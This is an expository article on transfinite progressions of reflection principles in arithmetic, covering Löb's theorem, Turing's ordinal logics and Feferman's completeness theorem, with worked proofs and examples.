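# Extending trust in one's own reasoning: transfinite progressions of reflection principles

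## What a theory can prove about its own soundness

A transfinite progression of reflection principles is a sequence of formal theories in which each theory adds to the earlier ones one or more axioms stating that whatever those earlier theories prove is true. Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1939 as "ordinal logics", and the logician Solomon Feferman gave it its general form in 1962. Both were responding to Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. People who accept the axioms of such a theory usually believe it is consistent anyway, and see no harm in adding that belief as a new axiom. The enlarged theory is stronger, but Gödel's theorem applies to it too, so they can repeat the step. They can then ask how often they may repeat it and what they gain. Proof theorists use progressions to measure the strength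 of theories, while philosophers are more interested in what someone who trusts a body of principles may believe about them.

### Peano arithmetic and coded proofs

The usual starting theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms state that zero is not the successor of any number, that numbers with equal successors are equal, and how addition and multiplication work. Then comes induction. Cockburn (2013), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, gives the traditional form: if a set of numbers contains zero, and also the successor of each of its members, it contains every number. PA cannot use that form as it stands, because PA is a first-order theory, which means that its variables stand for numbers and never for sets of numbers. Instead PA has one induction axiom for each formula A(x) of its language:

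A(0) ∧ ∀x (A(x) → A(x+1)) → ∀x A(x)

A schema is an infinite family of axioms with a common shape. A computer can tell whether a given formula belongs to this schema, and the later arguments rely only on this fact. Throughout, S stands for any theory that includes PA and whose axioms a computer can list.

PA has symbols for numbers but none for formulas or proofs, so Gödel gave each formula a code number. In *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the philosopher Ted Sider teaches a scheme in which the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the equals sign has the number 5. The code for a string is the product of the first prime raised to the number of the first symbol, the second prime raised to the number of the second symbol, and so on. The formula 0=0 therefore has the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,430. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so the code determines the formula. A proof is a finite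 list of formulas, and applying the same method to their codes turns the list into a single number.

"y codes a proof of φ in S" is a statement about numbers. Frittaion (2024), in *Iterating Reflection over Intuitionistic Arithmetic*, defines it to mean that y codes a finite sequence that ends in φ, and that each member of the sequence is a logical axiom, is an axiom of S, or follows from earlier members by a rule of logic. Putting "there is a number y such that" in front of this statement gives the provability predicate of S, usually abbreviated □φ and read "S proves φ". □φ contains the code number of φ, not φ itself, so it is a claim that a certain kind of number exists.

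Three facts about □, the derivability conditions, do most of the work in this area:

- P1: if S proves φ, then S proves □φ.
- P2: S proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- P3: S proves □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds because an actual proof has a code number, and checking that number is a finite calculation that can be done inside S. P2 holds because joining the two proofs end to end and adding ψ as a last line gives a proof of ψ. Proving P3 means carrying out the argument for P1 within S, which takes about a dozen tedious pages according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. The list does not include □φ → φ, even though it seems more harmless than any of the three.

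### Consistency is less than soundness

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, or equivalently if it does not prove 0=1. It is sound if it proves only true statements, which for arithmetic means statements true of the ordinary natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, but not every consistent theory is sound, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives the standard counterexample.

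Con(S) is the sentence ¬□(0=1). The theorem is that if S is consistent, S does not prove Con(S). The condition is needed because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. For the same reason, a proof of Con(S) within S would have been little reassurance that S is consistent. But the theorem did undermine David Hilbert's hope of proving the consistency of strong theories within a weak and uncontroversial one. If the set theory ZFC, in which one can formalise most of mathematics, cannot prove Con(ZFC), then no weaker theory can either.

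A consistent theory can be unsound. Adding the axiom ¬Con(PA), the statement that PA proves a contradiction, to PA gives an example. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone assumes, this axiom is false, so the new theory is unsound. But the new theory is still consistent, because if the axiom led to a contradiction, PA would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The new theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0=1 in PA, but it also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not code such a proof. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent.

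### Why a theory cannot prove its own reliability

The local reflection principle for S, written Rfn(S), consists of all sentences of the form □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ. Volker Halbach's *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (2026) gives a very short proof that no consistent S proves them all. The proof uses the diagonal lemma, Gödel's device for self-reference. For any property C of code numbers that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence B such that S proves B ↔ C(the code of B). Taking C to be "is not provable in S" gives a sentence γ for which S proves γ ↔ ¬□γ. Suppose S also proves every instance of local reflection.

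1. From the equivalence, S proves □γ → ¬γ.
2. By local reflection for γ, S proves □γ → γ.
3. So S proves ¬□γ, since □γ would yield both γ and ¬γ.
4. By the equivalence again, S proves γ.
5. By P1, S proves □γ, which contradicts line 3.

The argument needs only P1 and a single instance of reflection. It leaves open which instances S can prove. Martin Löb settled that in 1955 while answering a question from Leon Henkin. Henkin had asked whether S proves a sentence H if it proves H ↔ □H, which makes H equivalent to its own provability. It does, by Löb's theorem: if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ. The theorem's converse is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves any conditional ending in φ. So S proves reflection for exactly the sentences it already proves, where reflection adds nothing.

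Löb's proof resembles a well-known paradox. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that C is true. Then both the conditional and its antecedent hold, so Santa Claus exists. This argument proves the conditional, which is C itself, so C is true and Santa Claus exists. Löb replaced truth with provability, which, unlike truth, can be defined in arithmetic. Assume that S proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ such that S proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

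1. S proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. Applying P1 and then P2 twice, S proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. By P3, S proves □ψ → □□ψ.
4. From lines 2 and 3, S proves □ψ → □φ.
5. By the assumption □φ → φ, S proves □ψ → φ.
6. That is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so S proves ψ.
7. By P1, S proves □ψ.
8. From lines 5 and 7, S proves φ.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 5. Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, because Con(S) is equivalent to □(0=1) → 0=1. If S proves Con(S), it therefore also proves 0=1.

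We can read this as a result about self-trust. Suppose a mathematician reasons strictly within S. If she is shown a proof of φ, she accepts φ, and she can check line by line that it is a proof. But she can't declare in advance that φ is true if a proof of it exists, unless φ is a sentence she can already prove.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives an example of the gap between proving every instance of a statement and proving the general statement. Let A(x) be "x does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA". For every number n, PA proves A(n). PA even proves that every A(n) is provable in PA. If n does not code such a proof, a calculation will confirm it, and if n does, then PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). Yet PA does not prove ∀x A(x), because that is Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. An artificial agent that must prove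 its successor's reasoning reliable before building it faces the same limit, known as the Löbian obstacle.

PA's inability to prove some instances of reflection seems a smaller loss than Arbital's *Löb's theorem* suggests in describing them as sentences that would massively increase our confidence in PA. Every inconsistent theory proves its own instances too, so proofs in PA itself would not seem to justify that much confidence. The assurance is worth having when it comes from another source, as it does for someone who already believes that the axioms are true.

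### Four statements of soundness

Such a person can choose what to add. In 1968, the logicians Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy described a reflection principle as, roughly, the formal assertion that a theory is sound. Logicians have several candidates of increasing strength for that assertion.

Con(S) is the weakest of these principles. For PA, it means that no number codes a proof of 0=1. It rules out contradictions, but a consistent theory can still prove false theorems, as PA plus ¬Con(PA) showed.

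Local reflection, Rfn(S), is the schema □φ → φ. It includes Con(S), as the instance in which φ is 0=1. Another instance, for PA, is that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent. Together with Con(PA), this implies that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA plus Con(PA). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA plus Con(PA) cannot prove its own consistency, so local reflection for PA is strictly stronger than Con(PA).

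Uniform reflection, RFN(S), has an axiom for each formula φ(x) with a free variable:

∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x))

Inside the box, x stands for a number's numeral, so the axiom means that for every number, if S proves φ of its numeral, then φ holds of the number. With A(x) from above as φ(x), the axiom is that for every x, if PA proves that x does not code a proof of a contradiction, then x does not code one. PA proves that the "if" part holds for every x, so this single axiom yields Con(PA). Local reflection also yields Con(PA), so the example does not separate the two principles. They differ because a proof can use only finitely many local axioms, each certifying a single instance such as φ(7), whereas one uniform axiom covers all the numbers. Halbach notes that, over PA, uniform reflection is equivalent to the schema ∀x □φ(x) → ∀x φ(x). This is a finite stand-in for the ω-rule, which infers ∀x φ(x)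 from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Halbach also doubts that it is obviously a statement of soundness, since it concerns what S proves about each number, while soundness concerns the truth of sentences.

Global reflection, GRfn(S), is a single sentence: for every x, if x codes a sentence that S proves, then that sentence is true. For example, global reflection for PA implies that if PA proves the sentence with code 2,430, which is 0=0, then that sentence is true. The schemas only list infinitely many axioms, none of which amounts to "S is sound". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* therefore calls global reflection the most natural and full expression of a system's soundness. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, so GRfn(S) needs a new symbol, a truth predicate, together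 with axioms for it. Without such axioms, the symbol could apply to every sentence, which would make the principle vacuous. Halbach's rule of thumb is that global reflection is only as strong as local or uniform reflection if the axioms merely equate the truth of each single sentence with that sentence. Global reflection is stronger when the axioms for truth are richer.

### Adding reflection and starting again

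Suppose someone accepts S and adds Rfn(S) to get a new theory, S(1). S(1) proves that S is consistent and, more generally, that S is reliable on each sentence. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because S and S(1) are different theories. But S(1) proves things that S does not, and Rfn(S) does not cover proofs that use the new axioms. S(1) also includes PA, and a computer can list the axioms of S(1), so Halbach's five-line argument applies to S(1) as well. If S(1) is consistent, it does not prove all of Rfn(S(1)). Adding that schema gives S(2), which, if consistent, does not prove all of Rfn(S(2)).

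The second step is as well motivated as the first. If S is sound, then every sentence □φ → φ is true, so S(1) is also sound. In a 1951 lecture quoted in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, Gödel made the related point that anyone who perceives with certainty that a given list of axioms is correct also perceives that they are consistent, and so has a mathematical insight that the axioms do not yield. This argument depends on the perception being right. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but adding its own consistency statement makes it inconsistent, because it already proves that PA is inconsistent and therefore that it is inconsistent itself.

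The reflection axioms at each stage of a progression must refer only to earlier stages. To avoid the stages, one could use the diagonal lemma to define a single theory U whose axioms are those of PA together with Con(U). But U then proves Con(U), so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The next theory after S(1), S(2), S(3) and so on is S(ω), which combines them all. A computer can list its axioms too. Any proof in S(ω) uses only finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in some S(n). S(ω) therefore proves the consistency of each S(n) but not its own. Applying reflection again gives S(ω+1).

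### Ordinals and how to name them

The symbol ω names the first ordinal number after all the finite ones. Ordinals measure the lengths of well-orderings, which are orderings in which every non-empty collection has a first member, so counting down always ends. The natural numbers in their usual order have length ω. In reverse order, …, 3, 2, 1, 0, they have no first member and so no ordinal length. Moving zero to the end of the usual order gives 1, 2, 3, …, 0, which has length ω+1 because zero now comes after infinitely many numbers. The even numbers followed by the odd ones, 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …, have length ω+ω. The positive integers can also be sorted by how many prime factors they have, counting repeats, and then by size. This puts 1 first, then the primes, then 4, 6, 9, 10 and so on, then 8, 12, 18 and so on, and the infinite sequence of infinite blocks has length ω². Larger ordinals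 include ω³, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and ε₀, the limit of this tower of powers.

An ordinal above zero is either a successor, such as ω+1, which comes directly after another ordinal, or a limit, such as ω or ω+ω, which does not. A progression adds reflection for the preceding theory at each successor and combines all the earlier theories at each limit.

The consistency statement for S(ω) has to be a sentence of arithmetic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* points out that the ordinals of set theory are not available there. The definition above would be enough for a set theorist, but arithmetic needs a finite description of every stage from which a computer can list the axioms. One solution is to use computable well-orderings, in which a program decides which of any two numbers comes first. The orderings just described are all computable. There are only countably many programs,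 so not every ordinal has a computable well-ordering. The first ordinal without one is the Church–Kleene ordinal.

The other solution is a system of ordinal notations, numbers that serve as names for ordinals. Stephen Kleene's set O is the standard one. Three rules generate it:

- 0 is the notation for the ordinal 0.
- If a is a notation for some ordinal, 2ᵃ is a notation for the next one.
- If e is the code of a program that halts on every input and whose outputs, for inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, are notations that climb in the ordering of O, then 3·5ᵉ is a notation for the limit of the ordinals they name.

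The rules define both the set and its ordering, in which a comes before 2ᵃ and each output of program e comes before 3·5ᵉ. So the numbers 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 denote the ordinals 0 to 5. If program e outputs this sequence and continues it in the same way, 3·5ᵉ denotes ω, and 2 to the power 3·5ᵉ denotes ω+1. Many other programs output the same sequence, or a subsequence such as 0, 2, 16, …, so ω has infinitely many notations.

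The theory at stage ω+1 depends on which notation one picks, because the notation determines the formula that describes the axioms, and the reflection principle is about that formula. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's Completeness Theorem*, call the construction intensional for this reason, and the same dependence affects computable well-orderings. Writing S(ω+1) is therefore a simplification, since the ordinal alone does not determine the theory. Turing's main theorem depends on the freedom to choose among notations for the same ordinal.

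A second difficulty is that no algorithm decides which numbers belong to O. To know that 3·5ᵉ is a notation, one must know that program e always halts and that its outputs always increase. A mistake about this can make a theory inconsistent, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* shows. A program can use its own code number, so there is a program e whose first output is 2 to the power 3·5ᵉ, the would-be successor of 3·5ᵉ. The theory attached to 3·5ᵉ then contains the theory attached to that successor, and with it a statement of its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, like U.

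### Levels of arithmetical sentences

Logicians sort sentences by their quantifiers to describe what a progression proves. The lowest level contains the Δ0 sentences, in which every quantifier has a bound, as in "some number below 100 divides 221", so a finite search settles them. A Σ1 sentence states that some number has a Δ0 property, and a Π1 sentence states that every number has one. A Π2 sentence begins "for every x there is a y such that" and a Σ2 sentence begins "there is an x such that for every y", each followed by a Δ0 condition. Each further alternation of quantifiers raises the level by one.

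The sentence □φ is Σ1, since it states that a proof exists, and Con(S) is Π1. The claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which a single counterexample would refute, is also Π1. The claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 is Π2, because it means that for every number there is such a pair beyond it. The claim that a given program halts on every input is also Π2, and any claim that 3·5ᵉ belongs to O includes a claim of that form.

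PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, since a true one has a witness and a calculation verifies it. A consistent S therefore proves no false Π1 sentence, because a false one has a counterexample, PA proves that it is a counterexample, and S would contradict itself. Con(S) thus guarantees soundness for Π1 sentences. A consistent theory can still prove a false Σ1 sentence, as PA plus ¬Con(PA) does. Local reflection has instances at every level, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a proof that however far one iterates it along notations in O, some true Π2 sentence remains unprovable. Turing had hoped to prove all of the true Π2 sentences this way.

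## Turing's ordinal logics

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, his doctoral thesis at Princeton under Alonzo Church, Turing (1938) asked how much of number theory one can prove by repeating the reflection step through the ordinals. He published the thesis as a paper in 1939. His purpose was "to avoid as far as possible the effects of Gödel's theorem". No consistent theory with a computable list of axioms proves every truth of arithmetic, but the theories of a progression might together prove them all. Turing called any mechanical method that assigns a sound logic to each name of an ordinal an "ordinal logic". He called an ordinal logic complete if every true sentence of a certain kind is provable in the logic assigned to some name.

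The sentences he had in mind were the Π2 sentences, which he called number-theoretic theorems. He showed that Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis can both take this form. Turing gives a brief reason for settling on Π2, although Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary* (2012), remarks that he does not explain the choice. Suppose someone claims that a new rule of inference for a formal system yields only formulas the system could already prove. That claim is Π2, because it means that for every formula the rule produces there is a proof without the rule. Turing thought one could plausibly argue that every mathematical theorem with a meaning of its own is in effect a claim of this sort, although he did not go that far.

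A useful complete ordinal logic would have reduced all the non-mechanical work in proving such theorems to judging whether a given expression really names an ordinal. Some judgment of that type has to remain. If a computer could recognise all the genuine names, it could also list everything provable at any of them, and the whole progression would be a single theory, which Gödel's theorem shows to be incomplete. Turing proved that no computer can recognise them all. Given a computable list of all the programs that define well-orderings, one could lay the orderings end to end and get a computable well-ordering longer than any on the list, so the list would not be complete.

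### Zero, successor and limit stages

Turing started from a version of the system of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and his names for ordinals were expressions in a calculus of Church's. Modern accounts usually start from PA and use Kleene's O, which *Truth and Turing*, an essay on the paper and its descendants, describes as equivalent to one of Turing's own systems of names. In these terms, writing S[a] for the theory that goes with the number a, the construction has three rules:

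- S[0] is PA.
- S[2ᵃ] is S[a] together with local reflection for S[a].
- S[3·5ᵉ] combines the theories S[b] for every output b of program e.

Turing states his reflection schema for every formula of the system, though he counts only the Π2 ones as significant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the schema as restricted to Π2 sentences. The difference does not affect his main theorem, which uses only the consistency statement.

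The rules define the theories in terms of one another, and the reflection axioms contain the formula that describes the axioms of the earlier theory. So the construction needs a single formula, "x is an axiom of S[a]", that contains its own code number. Pakhomov and colleagues use the diagonal lemma to obtain one for their version. The rules also have to cover numbers outside O, since no computer can filter those out, so numbers of the right form have theories even when they name no ordinal.

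The choice of notation starts to matter after the first limit because, as Turing insisted, a limit theory depends on the rule that generates the earlier theories as well as on the theories themselves. Suppose that programs e and f both output 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on. Then S[3·5ᵉ] and S[3·5ᶠ] have the same axioms, but the next stage adds statements about whatever e lists in one case and whatever f lists in the other. If PA cannot prove that the two programs agree, these statements can have different consequences. The published version, Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), finds that the choice of notation makes no difference at finite stages or at ω but does at ω+1.

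### The completeness theorem at ω+1

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a notation for ω+1 whose theory proves that sentence. A computer can construct the notation from the sentence. No single notation works for every true Π1 sentence because, as Pakhomov and colleagues point out, it would give a consistent theory with a computable list of axioms that proved all of them, which is impossible.

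Turing's own example was Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The theorem is equivalent to the sentence F, "no number has property P", where a number has P if it equals 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ × 7ⁿ for some positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n greater than 2. For instance, 99,225,000 = 2³ × 3⁴ × 5⁵ × 7² codes the equation 3² + 4² = 5², but it lacks P because n is only 2. A computer can test any number for P by factoring it.

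The proof needs a program with code number e. On input n, the program tests the numbers from 0 to n for P. If none of them has P, it outputs the ordinary notation for the ordinal n. If it finds a counterexample, a number that has P, it uses its own code number to output 2ᵈ, where d is 3·5ᵉ. This output is the would-be successor of the program's own limit, d.

1. Program e halts on every input, since it only ever tests finitely many numbers.
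2. F is true, so e never finds a number with P. Its outputs are 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on, which makes d a notation for ω and 2ᵈ a notation for ω+1.
3. Now suppose that F were false, and that some number m had P. From input m onwards, e would output 2ᵈ. By the limit rule, S[d] would then contain all of S[2ᵈ].
4. By the successor rule, S[2ᵈ] proves Con(S[d]). So S[d] would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.
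5. One can carry out steps 3 and 4 inside PA, including the proof of Gödel's theorem. So PA proves that if F is false, S[d] is inconsistent. Put the other way round, PA proves Con(S[d]) → F.
6. S[2ᵈ] includes PA and proves Con(S[d]), so it proves F.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this version. In Turing's original, a counterexample makes the program produce an expression equivalent to its own successor. The theory for that expression contains reflection for itself, so it is inconsistent for the same reason.

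Only step 2 uses the fact that F is true. The other steps would work just as well for a false sentence.

### What happens with a false sentence

Pierre de Fermat also believed that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime. For n from 0 to 4 these numbers are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, which are all prime. But for n = 5 the number is 4,294,967,297, which is 641 × 6,700,417. So "no n makes 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 composite" is a false Π1 sentence, and its first counterexample is 5.

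We build e and d for this sentence in the same way. On inputs 0 to 4 the program outputs 0, 1, 2, 4 and 16, as a proper notation for ω requires. On input 5 and every later input, it outputs 2ᵈ. The outputs no longer increase, so d is not in O, and by steps 3 and 4 both S[d] and S[2ᵈ] are inconsistent.

An inconsistent theory proves everything, so S[2ᵈ] proves that all of Fermat's numbers are prime. For every Π1 sentence, true or false, Turing's method therefore produces a theory that proves it, so the proof alone is no evidence that the sentence is true. It would be evidence for someone who knew that 2ᵈ was a genuine notation, but 2ᵈ is genuine exactly when the sentence is true. Watching the program run may not settle whether 2ᵈ is genuine, because the first counterexample could lie beyond the reach of any computer, and until then a bad notation gives the same outputs as a good one.

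Turing saw this and described his completeness theorem as "of no value". It shows that if Fermat's last theorem is true, one can prove it in his ordinal logic, but "the truth of the theorem would really be assumed" in accepting the notation. Welch adds that whether a number belongs to O is in general harder to decide than whether a Π1 sentence is true. For the numbers that Turing's method constructs, the two questions are equally hard.

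### Where the new theorem comes from

Although the proof takes ω+1 steps of reflection, the derivation of F in step 6 needs only PA and the single axiom Con(S[d]). It uses none of the earlier reflection steps contained in S[d], which include reflection for PA, reflection for the resulting theory, and so on without end. The logician Torkel Franzen (2003), in *Re: Progressions of theories*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, criticised a description of Turing's result that suggested the steps build on one another. According to Franzen, the sequence has to reach ω only because the construction first allows an unusual definition of a theory's axioms at a limit.

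A single step is enough if one allows an unusual definition at the start. Define x to be an axiom of PA* if x is an axiom of PA, or if x is the code of 0=1 and some number has P. A computer can list these axioms by listing those of PA while it searches for a number with P, adding 0=1 only if it finds one. Since Fermat's last theorem is true, it never finds one, and PA* has the same axioms as PA. But if some number did have P, PA* would have the axiom 0=1 and would be inconsistent. PA proves this conditional, so PA together with Con(PA*) proves F. This argument doesn't use ordinals, a self-referential program, or Gödel's theorem.

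PA proves that Con(PA*) is equivalent to the conjunction of Con(PA) and F, so adding Con(PA*) as an axiom is a roundabout way of adding Con(PA) and Fermat's last theorem. Similarly, in Turing's construction, PA proves that Con(S[d]) is equivalent to the conjunction of F and the consistency of S(ω) under its ordinary notation.

This affects the argument for adding reflection. Someone who accepts every axiom of PA has good reason to accept Con(PA), because she recognises those axioms in the usual definition of PA. But if she does not know whether Fermat's last theorem is true, she may have no reason to accept Con(PA*), even though PA* has the same axioms. Her trust in the axioms extends to a consistency statement only when the statement describes them in a way she can recognise. This is no problem at finite stages above PA with the usual definition, but at a limit she also has to know what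 the program lists.

She also needs to trust the starting theory, and no amount of reflection can supply that trust. Turing thought it would be "most unsound" to base metamathematics on his progression from *Principia*, because nobody knew whether all of *Principia*'s number-theoretic theorems were true. He preferred a progression that Church had in effect introduced, which starts from a system Church had proved valid.

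### Cheap completeness and the loss of depth

Completeness by itself is very easy to get. Turing gave an ordinal logic that is complete for all Π2 sentences and uses no ordinal other than ω. An example of a Π2 sentence is that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. To compare any two numbers m and n, a program can search for such a pair beyond m, then for one beyond n, and then answer according to the usual order. If the sentence is true, the program always answers and defines an ordering of length ω. If the sentence is false, some searches never end and the program does not define an ordering. The logic accepts the sentence when given this program as the name of an ordinal. It accepts every true Π2 sentence from some name, and it never accepts a falsehood from a program that does name an ordinal, but it is useless for finding out whether there are infinitely many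 such pairs.

Turing had wanted large ordinals with simple descriptions, but commented that he had instead got "small ordinals expressed in a very complex and artificial way". He had also hoped to rank theorems by depth, with deeper theorems needing larger ordinals. This ranking makes sense only if all names of the same ordinal give the same theorems, a property he called invariance. He proved that an ordinal logic with this property gains nothing from its infinite stages when the names are computable well-orderings.

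The argument is short for ω+1. Suppose an invariant logic proves some sentence B at ω+1 but at no finite stage. For any property P that a computer can test, consider the ordering of the natural numbers up to the first one with P, followed by one extra element. This ordering has length ω+1 if no number has P and is finite otherwise, so the logic proves B there exactly when no number has P. A computer could therefore list exactly the true Π1 sentences by searching for proofs of B. That is impossible, because it could then decide whether any given program halts.

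Feferman (1998), in *Ordinal logics*, concludes that the choice of notation is crucial, and that the whole idea becomes problematic for its intended use unless there is a clear rationale for choosing. Turing himself suggested fixing one notation for a large ordinal and using only the notations below it. This restores a ranking of sorts, but every theorem it ranks is then provable in a single theory, so the ranking covers only some of the truths Turing was after.

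### The Π2 sentences

Turing had proved completeness only for Π1 sentences, and he wanted it for Π2. He wrote that he expected his progression based on local reflection to be complete for Π2 sentences, but he could not prove it. Pakhomov and colleagues credit him with the stronger conjecture that this progression proves every truth of arithmetic. That goes beyond what he wrote, since he defined completeness only for Π2 sentences and warned that no ordinal logic could be complete for sentences that were too general. To argue this, he introduced the "oracle", an imaginary device that answers every Π2 question, though even a computer with access to one cannot solve every problem.

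His proof for Π1 sentences does not carry over, because it depends on the program detecting a counterexample. A counterexample to "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)" is a number x for which no such y exists, so a program looking for one searches forever and never outputs 2ᵈ. The limit theory then combines only the finitely many theories that the program had already listed, all of them sound, so it is consistent although the sentence is false. Its consistency therefore does not imply the sentence, and step 5 of the proof fails.

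A bad notation of this kind is harmless but proves nothing useful. A cleverer choice of program would not have fulfilled the hope, because local reflection leaves some true Π2 sentences unprovable at every notation in O. Welch reports that Turing found his results somewhat disappointing. According to Feferman, research on ordinal logics lapsed until the late 1950s.

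## Feferman's progressions and their completeness for arithmetic

Local reflection falls short of the Π2 sentences because all the stages of Turing's progression together prove only what PA proves when every true Π1 sentence is available as an extra axiom. Call that larger theory V. No computer can list its axioms, which does not matter here, because V serves only as a ceiling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that V contains S[a] for every notation a, by going through the three rules that build the progression:

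- S[0] is PA, and V contains PA.
- S[3·5ᵉ] combines earlier theories. If V contains each of them, it contains the combination.
- S[2ᵇ] adds the axioms □φ → φ to S[b], where □ stands for provability in S[b]. Suppose V contains S[b]. If S[b] proves φ, then so does V, and the conditional follows. If S[b] does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence and therefore an axiom of V, and the conditional follows again.

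The progression also proves every theorem of V. A proof in V uses finitely many true Π1 sentences, whose conjunction is equivalent to a single true Π1 sentence. By Turing's theorem, there is a notation whose theory proves that sentence. Frittaion attributes to Feferman the result that iterating consistency and iterating local reflection both yield, over all notations, exactly the theorems of V, even though local reflection is stronger than consistency at a single step.

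The sentence ρ, "every Σ1 sentence that PA proves is true", is a Π2 truth that V does not prove. Arithmetic can express ρ because truth for Σ1 sentences alone is definable in it. The sentence is Π2 because it means that for every PA-proof of a Σ1 sentence there is a number that witnesses the Σ1 sentence. If V proved ρ, the proof would use finitely many true Π1 sentences, so PA together with a single true Π1 sentence π would prove ρ. The following argument could then be carried out in PA + π. If PA + π were inconsistent, PA would prove ¬π, which is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence. By ρ, ¬π would then be true, contrary to π. So PA + π would prove its own consistency, which is impossible because PA + π is sound.

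Anyone who trusts PA would accept ρ, and one step of uniform reflection proves it. Let φ(x) be "x codes a true Σ1 sentence". If PA proves a Σ1 sentence, it also proves φ of that sentence's code, so the uniform axiom for φ yields ρ. The induction above fails for uniform reflection. For each number n, V proves □φ(n) → φ(n) by the same two cases, but the proofs for different numbers may need different Π1 axioms, and a single proof of the general statement can use only finitely many.

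### Feferman's theorem

Feferman (1962), in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*, studied progressions based on several reflection principles, including uniform reflection. In the uniform reflection progression, R[0] is PA, R[2ᵃ] is R[a] together with RFN(R[a]), and limits combine earlier theories as before. His completeness theorem is that every true sentence of arithmetic, with any number of quantifiers, is provable in R[a] for some notation a in O. The notation can always be chosen to name an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)), which is well below ε₀. As in Turing's theorem, no single notation works for every true sentence.

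The original proof is hard. It relies on Turing's trick of encoding the truth of a sentence in a notation, and Pakhomov and colleagues describe Feferman as applying the trick in increasingly entangled forms. They suspect this is why few people know the proof. A better way to understand the theorem is through an infinitary rule of inference that uniform reflection imitates.

### The ω-rule

The ω-rule infers ∀x φ(x) from all its instances. A proof that uses it is an infinite tree with the conclusion at the root, in which every branch reaches an axiom after finitely many steps. With this rule PA proves every arithmetical truth. This is fairly trivial, because PA already proves the true sentences without quantifiers, a true "there is" sentence follows from a true instance, and a true "for all" sentence follows from its instances, all of which are true. But to assemble such a proof, one would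 have to know in advance which sentences are true.

The recursive ω-rule is more demanding, because it requires a program that generates the whole tree, but it still proves every true sentence of arithmetic. Joseph Shoenfield proved this in 1959, and Pakhomov and colleagues point out that Kurt Schütte had already shown it in 1956. Schütte's method is a systematic search that splits a "for all" sentence into a separate branch for every number and, for a "there is" sentence, tries 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn. A branch ends when it reaches a true sentence without quantifiers. If the original sentence is true, every branch ends, and the record of the search is a proof by the ω-rule. If it is false, some branch goes on forever. The program runs the same search in both cases, so whoever writes it need not know whether the sentence is true.

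Uniform reflection can replace the recursive ω-rule. Suppose a program produces, for every n, a proof of φ(n) in R[b], and PA proves that it does. Then PA proves ∀x □φ(x), where □ is provability in R[b], and adding RFN(R[b]) gives ∀x φ(x). A finite proof at the next stage thus replaces infinitely many premises, and a tall tree of inferences becomes a long series of reflection steps along the notations. Frittaion takes the "true core" of Feferman's theorem to be that every statement PA proves with the recursive ω-rule is also provable by some iteration of uniform reflection. Completeness then follows from Shoenfield's result.

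Over Heyting arithmetic, which is PA without the law of excluded middle, iterated uniform reflection also proves exactly what the recursive ω-rule proves, a result that Frittaion credits to Dragalin. But it is not complete, because no iteration proves the sentence "every program either halts or does not halt", which PA proves immediately. Any sentence provable by iterated reflection over Heyting arithmetic is realizable, meaning roughly that a program can compute witnesses for its existence claims and choose a true side of each "or". A program that did so for this sentence would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

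### A proof in three steps

A much shorter proof of Feferman's theorem appeared in January 2025, in the published version of the paper by Pakhomov and colleagues. It uses computable orderings instead of notations from O. The proof assigns to each element a of an ordering L a theory T(a), which consists of PA and uniform reflection for T(b) for every b that comes before a. The theory of the whole ordering, T(L), consists of PA and uniform reflection for T(b) for every b in L. If L has one element, T(L) is PA with one step of reflection.

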